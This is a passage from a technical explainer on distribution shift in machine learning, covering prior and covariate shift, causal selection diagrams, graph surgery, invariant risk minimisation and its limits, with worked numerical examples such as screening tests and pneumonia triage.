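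Tasche proves that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set, so a good fit does not show that all the features in the set have shifted. He also found inconsistencies in both versions of SEES that could keep them from finding the best solution. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) introduces a method that identified the shifted features with up to 60% higher accuracy than SEES. The experimenters created those shifts by splitting the data on chosen features, so they knew which features had shifted.

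### New classes among stable old ones

The models so far all assume overlap, which a new class violates. A different model keeps the class-conditional distributions of the old classes and adds an unknown distribution $N(x)$ for the new one:

$$Q(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{old}}Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)+\alpha\,N(x),\qquad \sum_{y\ \text{old}}Q(y)=1-\alpha.$$

The share $\alpha$ of the new class is not identifiable without a further assumption. If the new class could have any distribution over inputs, it could partly overlap with the old classes, and some apparent members of the old classes might belong to it. Unlabelled data still provide a limit, because the new class cannot contribute a negative number of cases, so $Q(x)\ge Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)$ for every old class $y$ and every input $x$.

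Suppose that a model distinguishes two diseases, A and B. A certain rash occurs in 40% of patients with A and never with B, and a certain lesion occurs in 25% of patients with B and never with A. In deployment 20% of patients have the rash, so at most $0.20/0.40=50\%$ can have disease A. If 10% have the lesion, at most $0.10/0.25=40\%$ can have disease B. At least 10% of the patients must therefore have something new. If doctors are confident that no new disease causes either sign, the limits become exact estimates, and the probability that a patient with symptoms $x$ has the new disease is

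$$Q(\text{new}\mid x)=1-\frac{\sum_{y\ \text{old}}Q(y)\,P(x\mid y)}{Q(x)}.$$

The same calculation would give the wrong answer if disease A had started to cause the rash more often. If the rash rate among its patients rose from 40% to 50%, a rash in 20% of all patients would mean that 40% of all patients had disease A, not 50%. A calculation that still used the old rate would therefore underestimate the share of the new disease.

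### Which models contain prior shift and covariate shift

| Model | Contains prior shift? | Contains covariate shift? | Can unlabelled data identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-scale change | Yes | No | If the classes cannot imitate each other |
| Stable features | Yes | No | If changes in different classes do not cancel |
| Factorizable joint shift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse joint shift | Yes | Only in some cases | If the other features separate the classes |
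| New class | Yes | No | If each old class has inputs of its own |

Factorizable joint shift is the only model in the table that includes both standard models as special cases. Because it is this general, it cannot be identified from unlabelled data.

Sparse joint shift and covariate shift overlap, but neither contains the other. Both hold if only the age distribution changes and everything else keeps its distribution given age. Chen and colleagues call this case sparse covariate shift. If the input distribution changes in a way that involves all the features, covariate shift may hold without sparse joint shift. In the screening example, sparse joint shift holds because age and disease change together, but covariate shift fails because the probability of disease given age and test result also changes. The shift in that example is not factorizable either, because the odds of disease fall by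 different amounts in the two age groups.

Tasche found a property that links sparse joint shift and covariate shift, and a developer can check it without labels. The property is that the remaining features keep their distribution given the shifted ones, $Q(x_R\mid x_I)=P(x_R\mid x_I)$. When it holds, and under mild conditions, either both models hold or neither does. A developer who is confident that one of them holds can then use covariate shift, which is easier to handle. The property does not show that either model holds, since the labels may have changed in some other way.

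Stable features are also linked to factorizable joint shift. Suppose that, in both training and deployment, the stable features contain all the information about the label that the full input contains. Then the posterior depends only on the stable features, and prior shift holds for those. The ordinary Bayes correction gives the right posterior for the full input, even though the distribution of the other features within each class may have changed. Tasche concludes that in this case it might make sense to skip the search for stable features and run EM on the original model. If the unstable features contain extra information about the label, the result is not guaranteed to be correct.

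### The worst case in a set of distributions

A developer who cannot say what form the change will take may still be willing to limit its size. Worst-case methods, also called distributionally robust or adversarial methods, define a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible deployment distributions and choose the model with the lowest loss in the least favourable one:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ R_Q(f).$$

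The set often contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of $P$. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. For a loss between 0 and 1, the formula for the loss gap in the first section implies

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\rho.$$

This bound holds for a change in any factor, but it can be very loose. In the example that opened this section, the training and deployment distributions are 0.45 apart. The test's error rate was 15% in training, so the bound allows up to 60% in deployment, but the actual rate is 29%.

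A smaller set gives a more useful answer. Suppose a developer knows that the prevalence will be 5% and that the test will catch 90% of sick people, but knows only that the false-positive rate will be between 10% and 30%. The table gives the total loss per 1,000 people, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed case as 5.

| Rule | False-positive rate 20% | False-positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
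| Act on alarms | 215 | 310 |
| Ignore the test | 250 | 250 |

A developer who expects the old rate of 20% will act on the alarms. The worst-case rule ignores the test. This avoids the loss of 310, but makes the loss 35 units larger than necessary if the rate is still 20%. If the maximum rate were set at 20% instead of 30%, the worst-case rule would act on the alarms too. The result depends heavily on the set of possible rates, which the developer has to choose without deployment labels.

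*Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) argues that worst-case methods can be too pessimistic for changes that no adversary controls. It also cites benchmarks in which neither these methods nor methods that look for stable features consistently beat ordinary training.

### Random shifts

Bansak and colleagues assume that social and economic change is the sum of many small, unpredictable events. Under this assumption, the conditional distribution has no stable part to find, but its changes are as likely to go in one direction as the other. Their main application is the placement of asylum seekers, where an algorithm predicts how each family would fare in each possible location. The outcome takes two periods to appear, so the newest complete records are already old, and the economy may have changed since.

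Their model lets the distribution of background characteristics $X$ change arbitrarily, provided that the same values remain possible. For any event $A$ about the outcomes, the conditional probability $P(A\mid x)$ changes by a random amount $S$ from one period to the next, with

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(S)=\kappa\,P(A\mid x)\,\big(1-P(A\mid x)\big).$$

The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the shift. With $\kappa=0.01$, a probability of 50% typically changes by about 5 percentage points, and a probability of 5% by about 2. Changes can be correlated across people, as in an economic boom, but a change in one period must not predict the change in the next.

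Let $Y_1$ be an outcome after one period and $Y_2$ the outcome of interest after two. Bansak and colleagues compare three ways to predict $Y_2$ for people who arrive today:

- The standard approach fits $Y_2$ to $X$ using people who arrived two periods ago.
- The proxy approach fits $Y_1$ to $X$ using people who arrived one period ago.
- The hybrid approach learns from the older group how $Y_2$ depends on $Y_1$ and $X$, uses this to predict $Y_2$ for the newer group, and then fits those predictions to $X$.

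With unlimited data, and apart from a small term proportional to $\kappa_1\kappa_2$, the mean squared errors of the standard and hybrid approaches are

$$\text{standard: }\ \kappa_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y_2\mid X)\big]+K,\qquad \text{hybrid: }\ \kappa_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y_2\mid X,Y_1)\big]+K.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ is the strength of the older shift and $\kappa_2$ is the strength of the more recent one. The term $K=\kappa_2\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y_2\mid X)]$ is the error from the more recent shift, which no approach can avoid. In both formulas, the strength of the shift multiplies the variation in outcomes that the predictors don't explain. When this variation is large, important causes are missing from the data and can change unnoticed.

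Suppose the unexplained variance is 100 without the early outcome and 36 with it, and both shifts have strength 0.02. The error is then $2+2=4$ for the standard approach and $0.72+2=2.72$ for the hybrid. The proxy approach has an additional error whenever $Y_1$ differs systematically from $Y_2$, even if nothing shifts.

Knowing $Y_1$ can only reduce the unexplained variance, so under these assumptions the hybrid is never worse than the standard approach, apart from the small term. Bansak and colleagues note that the assumptions fail if, for example, the middle period was a pandemic and conditions have since returned to normal. The second change then reverses the first, and the older data are the better guide. In their tests on asylum-seeker placement in the Netherlands and an early-childhood education programme in the United States, the hybrid had substantially lower errors than either alternative.

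### When more training data increase the error

In the first section, more training data did not close the gap between the two expected losses, but under a strong enough concept shift, more data can make a model worse. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) derives the exact error for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The training data follow $y=\beta\cdot x+\text{noise}$. In deployment the inputs have the same distribution, but the coefficients change to $\tilde\beta$. Two numbers describe the change: the ratio of the lengths of the two coefficient vectors, $s=\|\tilde\beta\|/\|\beta\|$, and the angle $\theta$ between them.

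The derivation lets the number of examples and the number of features grow together in a fixed ratio. It assumes that the penalty is the best one for the training distribution, which cross-validation would approximately find. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{R_Q}{\|\beta\|^2}=s^2+(1-r)\,(1-2s\cos\theta).$$

Here $R_Q$ is the expected squared error in deployment, excluding the unavoidable noise, and $r$ is the corresponding error on the training distribution, divided by $\|\beta\|^2$. Since $r$ falls from 1 with no data to 0 with unlimited data, only the sign of the last bracket determines whether more data help. If $s\cos\theta$ is more than one half, the deployment error falls as the training set grows. If it is less than one half, the error rises from the first examples, and a model that always predicted zero would do better. The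 noise affects how quickly the error changes but not whether it rises or falls.

The product $s\cos\theta$ measures how much of the old relation remains. If all the coefficients shrink by the same factor, more data increase the error when the coefficients lose more than half their size. If the vector keeps its length but rotates, more data increase the error when the angle exceeds 60°. If some features keep their effect and the others lose theirs completely, more data help only when the features that keep their effect account for more than half of the original squared coefficients. When their share is 80%, unlimited data reduce the error from 0.8 to 0.2, in units of $\|\beta\|^2$. When it is 30%, unlimited data raise the error from 0.3 to 0.7.

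The pattern is more complicated when the features have different variances, because ridge regression learns the effects of high-variance features first. If only the effects of the low-variance features have changed, more data can reduce the error at first and then increase it, as the model begins to learn relations that no longer hold. The error can instead rise first and fall later if the effects of the high-variance features have changed. Double descent, in which the error of a poorly tuned model peaks at an intermediate amount of data, is a different effect, because the optimal penalty removes that peak.

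Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviour in a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. They trained it on about a million linear regression tasks in 32 dimensions, each presented as a series of worked examples followed by a question. They then changed the coefficients between the examples and the question. The transformer's errors closely matched the theory, and when the shift was strong, more examples made its answers worse. Image classification experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, showed qualitatively similar effects.

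A developer cannot calculate $s\cos\theta$ from unlabelled data, because the inputs have the same distribution before and after the shift. With a small labelled sample from deployment, the developer could directly compare models trained on different amounts of old data.

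## How does knowledge of causes decide which distribution stays fixed?

Each correction described so far relies on a developer's judgement that some distribution has stayed fixed. Developers often cannot confirm that judgement from unlabelled data, but knowing what causes what can give them a reason to believe it.

### Independence of mechanism and input

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) split a joint distribution into the distribution of the cause, $P(\text{cause})$, and the mechanism that turns causes into effects, $P(\text{effect}\mid\text{cause})$. They assume that neither part contains information about the other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. One of their examples is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Genetic sequences differ between species, but evolution has probably kept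 the basic splicing machinery the same, so a model of splicing learned from one species might work for another.

If the inputs cause the label, the mechanism is $P(Y\mid X)$, and a change in the inputs produces covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, and a change in the label produces prior shift. Many machine-learning problems are of the second kind. In handwriting recognition, for instance, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. The usual definitions of these shifts mention only the distributions, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues also include causal direction, so covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the label and prior shift only where the label causes the inputs.

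The direction matters because a single change in a cause appears as two changes when the joint distribution is factorised from effect to cause. Let $X$ be smoking status and $Y$ be lung cancer. Suppose that 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, and that the share of smokers falls from 25% to 10%. In the causal direction, only $P(X)$ has changed. In the other direction, both $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ have changed, since the cancer rate has fallen from 3% to 1.8% and the share of smokers among cancer patients from 75% to 50%. A developer who saw the lower cancer rate and corrected for prior shift would reduce a smoker's estimated risk to about 5.5%, although the true risk is still 9%. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore advise that when inputs cause the label and the label's distribution changes, the developer should first find out whether the change came from $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid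 X)$.

Their assumption also implies that extra unlabelled inputs cannot help a model learn $P(Y\mid X)$ when $X$ causes $Y$, but may help when $Y$ causes $X$. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in the results of three earlier studies. This evidence is indirect because it concerns learning from one distribution and does not test whether mechanisms stay the same when the environment changes.

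Sometimes the causal direction can be inferred from the data themselves. If the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of this form usually fits in only one direction. The main exception is a linear function with normally distributed noise, which fits equally well in both.

### Hidden causes, selection and changing mechanisms

The argument from causal direction assumes that no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Hospital departments have their own equipment and conventions, which affect the text, orientation and colouring of the images. If some departments also see more pneumonia, the model will learn to associate the style of their images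 with the disease. Neither style nor pneumonia causes the other, so no mechanism between them could stay fixed, and the association can disappear when a department buys a new scanner.

The way people are selected for a data set can also override the causal direction. Suppose researchers collect the records of everyone with lung cancer and a random tenth of the people without it. About 50% of smokers in their data have cancer, compared with 9% in the general population, so $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the two even though smoking causes cancer. The share of smokers among cancer patients is still 75%, so the correction for prior shift is appropriate.

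More generally, let $s(x,y)$ be the probability that a case from the deployment population enters the training data. The training distribution is then

$$P(x,y)\ \propto\ s(x,y)\,Q(x,y).$$

If $s$ is never zero and depends only on $x$, the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on $y$, the result is prior shift, regardless of causal direction. If it is a product of one factor for $x$ and one for $y$, the result is factorizable joint shift. A survey that over-represents university students, an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, could produce any of these shifts, depending on how being a student relates to the inputs and the label.

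A mechanism can also change on its own, as $P(X\mid Y)$ did when a new reagent raised the readings of a blood marker. Independence means only that a change in prevalence is not evidence that the mechanism has changed. Part of a mechanism may stay the same when the rest changes. Schölkopf and colleagues consider cases in which $Y=\varphi(X)+\text{noise}$ and the noise changes but the function $\varphi$ does not. The posterior then changes, but a developer with labelled data from both periods can combine them to learn $\varphi$.

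The inputs often include both causes and effects of the label. Age and smoking affect the risk of a disease, and the disease causes symptoms. A single arrow between $X$ and $Y$ cannot represent this, so researchers draw a graph with an arrow for each direct causal influence.

### Selection diagrams

In a causal graph, each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. If the graph has no loops and includes all common causes, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

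$$P(v_1,\dots,v_k)=\prod_i P\big(v_i\mid \text{direct causes of } v_i\big).$$

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in 2011. A selection diagram adds to a causal graph a square node $S$ with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. Covariate shift is $S\to X\to Y$, and prior shift is $S\to Y\to X$. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) calls a prediction stable if it does not depend on any $S$. A stable prediction uses the same formula in every environment, however much those mechanisms change.

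Developers can draw such a diagram before they have any deployment data. *Tutorial* calls this approach proactive, and uses "reactive" for methods that adjust a model to unlabelled deployment inputs. Reactive methods cannot be used until the deployment environment exists. The diagram specifies which changes the model's predictions must not depend on.

### A diagnosis that depends on prescribing policy

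Subbaswamy and colleagues use the example of a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from two inputs: whether a patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Their diagram contains these arrows:

- Smoking → lung cancer
- Smoking → aspirin, because doctors prescribe it to smokers, who are at risk of heart disease
- Lung cancer → chest pain
- Aspirin → chest pain, which it relieves
- $S$ → aspirin, because hospitals have different prescribing policies

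The data do not record smoking. Let $t$ stand for whether the patient has cancer, $a$ for aspirin and $c$ for chest pain. An ordinary model learns

$$P(t\mid a,c)\ \propto\ P(t\mid a)\,P(c\mid t,a).$$

The first factor varies between hospitals because it depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin. Where they prescribe it mainly to smokers, taking aspirin is a sign of smoking and therefore of a higher cancer risk, but it is no longer such a sign where they prescribe it differently. The second factor is the mechanism that produces chest pain, which is the same in every hospital.

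Leaving out aspirin does not solve the problem, because the prescribing policy also affects how many patients have chest pain. The only stable choice of inputs is to use none, which gives every patient the average risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead replace the unstable factor with $P(t)$:

$$P(t\mid c,\,do(a))\ \propto\ P(t)\,P(c\mid t,a).$$

The notation $do(a)$ stands for a hypothetical intervention that sets aspirin use directly, regardless of smoking. In the graph, it deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from $S$, which is called graph surgery. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because ordinary training data are enough to estimate both factors.

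This numerical example uses the earlier figures for smoking and cancer, so 3% of all patients have cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients not on aspirin, the figures are 80% and 20%. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A second hospital ignores smoking when giving aspirin, and a third reverses the training hospital's policy.

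| | Pain despite aspirin | Pain without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| True cancer risk in the training hospital | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| True cancer risk where policy ignores smoking | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| True cancer risk where the policy is reversed | 9.0% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary model's prediction in every hospital | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Graph surgery's prediction in every hospital | 15.7% | 11.0% |

Graph surgery still uses the fact that pain despite aspirin is stronger evidence of cancer than pain without it. Its predictions are exactly right only in a hospital that ignores smoking. In the training hospital, it is less accurate than the ordinary model because it ignores what aspirin reveals about smoking. Under the reversed policy, both methods rank the two patients in the wrong order, but graph surgery is off by 7 and 8 percentage points, while the ordinary model is off by 17 and 13.

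A stable predictor has to discard more information if the mechanism that produces the label can change too. With an arrow from $S$ to cancer, graph surgery has to drop $P(t)$ as well, which amounts to assuming that the classes are equally common. For the screening test, the predicted risk after an alarm would then be 82% in every population, however rare the disease. A developer with unlabelled deployment data would do much better to estimate the new prevalence from it.

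When a graph contains hidden variables, the training data may not determine the distribution that an intervention would produce. Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that searches all the possible interventional distributions, and they prove that it finds a stable one whenever the data determine one. The proof assumes that the graph is correct. If the graph is missing an arrow from $S$, the supposedly stable prediction may still depend on the hospital.

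Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria later arranged stable predictions in three levels, according to how precisely they remove unstable arrows. At the first level, the developer can only choose which inputs to use, and often loses stable information along with the unstable. At the second level, interventions delete all the arrows into a variable. At the third level, counterfactuals can delete just one of those arrows, by using the value the variable would have had if one of its causes had been different. This requires further assumptions about the equations that generate the data.

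### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known example of an unstable mechanism is the pneumonia-triage case from the first section, which comes from a mid-1990s American project that aimed to treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

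A less accurate system in the same project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A model that recommended treating them at home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

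Suppose that without intensive care 20% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients die, and that intensive care cuts both risks by three quarters. A hospital sends 90% of asthma patients and 10% of the others to intensive care, regardless of how ill they are. The death rates in its records are then

$$0.9\times5\%+0.1\times20\%=6.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times2.5\%+0.9\times10\%=9.25\%.$$

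Asthma doubles the risk of death under either kind of care, but it appears to reduce the risk by almost a third. In Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria's graph of this case, the arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because it depends on admission policy. If the data had recorded who received intensive care, the risk of death given asthma and the type of care would have been stable, and a doctor could have looked up the risk without intensive care.

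*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of an AAAS talk on the case, adds a second explanation, which is that asthma patients probably notice breathing trouble earlier and go to hospital sooner. Any benefit from arriving early remains when the model is deployed, because patients arrive before a doctor decides whether to admit them. Intensive care comes after that decision, so the model's advice could remove it.

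The project could have repaired the neural networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. In the numerical example, removing the feature would still be dangerous. If a tenth of the patients had asthma, the model would give everyone a risk of about 9%, less than half the true risk of an asthma patient at home. The project rejected the neural networks mainly because nobody could tell what other such patterns they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment. The project went ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression.

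Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that earlier and more intensive care explained those patterns as well. An expert can delete or redraw such terms in a readable model, but has to know enough about the hospital to recognise which are wrong.

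### The environment as a variable

When nobody can draw the graph, data from several environments may reveal which relations are stable. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* represents the environment by a variable $E$, whose values could be hospitals, regions or years. Its definition of environmental change, which the first section gave in words, requires a content feature $C(X)$ and an environmental feature $Z(X)$ such that

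$$P(Y\mid C(X),E=e)=P(Y\mid C(X),E=e')\quad\text{for all } e,e',$$

$$P(Y\mid Z(X),E=e)\ne P(Y\mid Z(X),E=e')\quad\text{for some } e,e'.$$

In other words, $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $C(X)$, but not given $Z(X)$. The content feature must also be sufficient for good predictions, meaning that in every environment, the lowest possible error rate using $C(X)$ alone must be about as low as the lowest using the whole input.

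In the example of waterbirds and landbirds, the bird is the content feature and the background is the environmental one. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures and 50% of deployment pictures. The probability that a picture with a watery background shows a waterbird falls from 95% to 50%. If the bird's shape determines its kind, the probability of each kind given the whole picture does not change. The same change is then a concept shift for a model that uses only the background and a covariate shift for one that uses the whole picture.

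Most prior shifts have no content feature under this definition, because a new class prior changes the posterior given any useful feature when the classes overlap, as they do in the screening example.

### Invariant prediction and invariant risk minimisation

If the mechanism that produces the label does not change, the distribution of the label given its direct causes is the same in every environment, whatever happens to the other variables. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses this fact to look for the causes. It tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the label in all training environments, then keeps the features that belong to every subset that passes. Related methods keep the subset that predicts best among those that pass. None of these methods can find a useful subset in the aspirin example, where only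 the empty set is stable.

Testing subsets is also of little use for images, because no single pixel is a cause or an effect of the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a representation $\Phi(X)$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states its objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

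where $R_e$ is the expected loss in training environment $e$. The constraint requires a single classifier $w$, applied to the representation, to be the best one in every environment. This is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice developers fix $w=1$ and penalise the gradient of the loss at that point:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big(R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big).$$

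If the gradient is not zero in some environment, a different $w$ would do better there.

Suppose two equally common classes differ in shape and colour. Shape matches the label in 75% of cases in every environment. Colour matches it in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% in deployment. An ordinary model relies on colour and is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in deployment. A model based on shape is right 75% of the time in both.

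The best colour model for the pooled data is 85% confident in each prediction. This is too low for the first environment and too high for the second, so neither gradient is zero, and their squares add up to about 0.015. The shape model has no penalty, because 75% is the right confidence in both environments. Summed over the two environments, the logistic loss is 0.85 for the colour model and 1.12 for the shape model. The shape model therefore has the lower total only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

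The penalty works here only because colour matches the label at different rates in the two environments. If the rate were 90% in both, colour would look invariant and the method would not reject it.

### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), analyzes how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, the inputs combine core features with $d_e$ environmental features, all normally distributed within each class. The core features' distribution within each class is the same in every environment, while the environmental features' class averages vary. They prove that if the representation is linear, and under mild further conditions, more than $d_e$ environments are enough for IRM to discard the environmental features. With $d_e$ or fewer, there is generally a solution that uses environmental features,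 satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, and has a lower training loss than the best model based on core features alone.

This can happen because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1 within each class, and their averages in the first environment are $(2,1)$ for one class and $(-2,-1)$ for the other. In the second environment, the averages are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Each feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum averages $3$ for one class and $-3$ for the other in both environments, so IRM would use the sum. If the averages in deployment were $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, the sum would point to the wrong class. A third training environment with averages $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ would expose the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same non-zero average in all three. Images could have thousands of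 environmental features, but developers rarely have data from that many environments.

The second objection concerns non-linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only core features for inputs close to the training data, but also uses environmental features everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training inputs fall in the region where it uses environmental features. When the environment changes enough, nearly all deployment inputs fall in that region, and the model does no better than one trained in the ordinary way.

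Replies to this work have mostly accepted the results and proposed other algorithms. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) looks for directions in which the distribution within a class does not vary between environments. It still needs $d_e+1$ environments if it compares only averages, but a small fixed number is enough if it also compares variances and correlations, provided that these differ between environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for a variant of the original model that needs the number of environments to grow only with the logarithm of $d_e$. These results show that invariance does not always require a huge number of environments, but they depend on simplified models with normally distributed features. They do not fix IRM itself or give any guarantee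 for deep networks trained on photographs.

Zhao regards the practical penalty as a heuristic that can be sensitive to the model's scaling and the optimisation method. For Zhao, the main scientific question is whether the available environments vary enough to identify the invariant predictor. This depends more on how developers collect data than on which algorithm they choose.

### Stability and average accuracy

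A stable model can be a poor choice even when the method that produced it worked perfectly. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria prove that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, a stable predictor has the same squared error in every environment. An unstable predictor has a lower error close to the training environment and a much higher error far from it, so the better choice depends on how large a change the developer expects.

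A simulation tested this with one unstable coefficient, which was 5 in training. Its deployment values were drawn from normal distributions centred on 5 with different standard deviations. The unstable predictor did better on average when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher at every standard deviation tested.

They found a similar pattern in 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme. They trained random forests on one season to predict the square root of the number of rentals per hour, then tested them on the other three seasons. One model used all four weather measurements, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for invariant features had selected.

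| Squared error | All four measurements | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average in the other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range in the other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was more predictable but worse on average. The search for invariant features also used data from all four seasons, an advantage a real developer would lack.

On the same data, graph surgery had a lower error than ordinary regression in four of eight combinations of year and season, and a higher error in the other four. It tended to have the lower error where ordinary regression did badly. Subbaswamy and colleagues did not know the true causal graph, so they assumed a plausible one. Anchor regression, which guards only against changes of limited size, did at least as well as ordinary regression in all eight combinations. Full stability therefore makes most sense where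 a rare large failure would be much worse than a slightly higher average error, as in the pneumonia case.

### Tracing a shift to its source

Causal graphs can also help find the cause of a change that a monitoring system detects after deployment. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes maps that cover both the software and the world that supplies its data. Its example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotional offers. If the model's rankings change, the cause might be a failed data job, a new version of the model or a real change in how customers behave. A failed data job calls for a software repair, while a change in customer behavior may call for retraining.

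The proposed procedure has three steps:

1. A map of the whole system identifies which subsystem the change came from, and therefore which team should investigate.
2. A more detailed map of that subsystem looks for a faulty component, such as a parser that loses some of the activity records.
3. If the software seems to be working, a map of the environment tests whether outside causes, such as a change in the customers' ages or a service outage, can explain the change.

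At each step, an attribution method compares the mechanisms before and after the change. Suppose the share of customers who are young rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of young customers who are active falls from 50% to 30%. The share of older customers who are active stays at 20%. Overall activity falls from 32% to 26%. If only the age distribution had changed, activity would have risen to 38%, and if only the behaviour of young customers had changed, it would have fallen to 24%. The size of each contribution depends on which change comes first in the calculation. Shapley values, one of the methods that the 2025 paper suggests, average over both orders. They attribute a rise of 4 percentage points to the age distribution and a fall of 10 points to the change in behaviour.

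The calculation shows which mechanism changed but not why. Young customers might appear less active because they have found a competitor or because the software stopped recording some of their activity. If no variable on the map explains the change, the procedure ends without an answer, and the cause may be a software fault or something in the environment that the map leaves out. The paper describes the method and a plan for evaluating it, so its usefulness in a working company is still unknown.

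## What can unlabelled deployment data establish?

Suppose the screening test result is the only input. The test's alarm rate was 55% in the training population and is 23.5% in deployment. By the earlier calculations, this implies a prevalence of 5% under prior shift and about 28% under covariate shift.

| Per 1,000 people in deployment | If prior shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
|---|---|---|
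| Alarms | 235 | 235 |
| Sick | 50 | 277 |
| Healthy people with an alarm | 190 | 43 |
| Sick people missed | 5 | 85 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 19% | 82% |
| Share of all results that are wrong | 19.5% | 12.8% |

Both columns have the same number of alarms, so testing another million people would not show which one is right. The developer cannot tell whether the test has become better or worse. Its error rate was 15% in training and is now either 19.5% or 12.8%.

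Without either assumption, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If every result were correct, 23.5% of people would be sick, and if every result were wrong, 76.5% would be.

### What the data can rule out

Tasche states the general result that data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. The result assumes that overlap holds and that the developer has enough data to know both $P$ and $Q(X)$ perfectly, so a larger sample or a better estimator would not help. The labelled training data determine $P$ and the unlabelled deployment data determine $Q(X)$, but together they leave $Q(Y\mid X)$ undetermined. Prior shift and covariate shift are different assumptions about how to fill in that factor.

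Unlabelled data can still sometimes rule out prior shift. Under prior shift, the new input distribution must be a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions. The screening test raises an alarm for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so no mixture of the two groups could have an alarm rate of 10%. Unlabelled data cannot rule out covariate shift if overlap holds, because the old posterior combined with any new input distribution gives a valid joint distribution.

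Prior shift is easier to refute with more inputs. If prior shift holds, the adjusted count must give the same total prevalence whether the developer applies it to the whole population or to separate groups, however the inputs are used to define those groups. Tasche suggests using this as a check. In the earlier example with an alarm rate of 33%, the adjusted count gave a total prevalence of 19% when applied to the whole population but 5% when applied to each age group separately. In a large sample, a difference of this size would rule out prior shift, but it would not establish covariate shift, which also failed to hold in that example. If the two estimates had agreed, they would have been consistent with prior shift, but a different kind of shift could also have produced that agreement.

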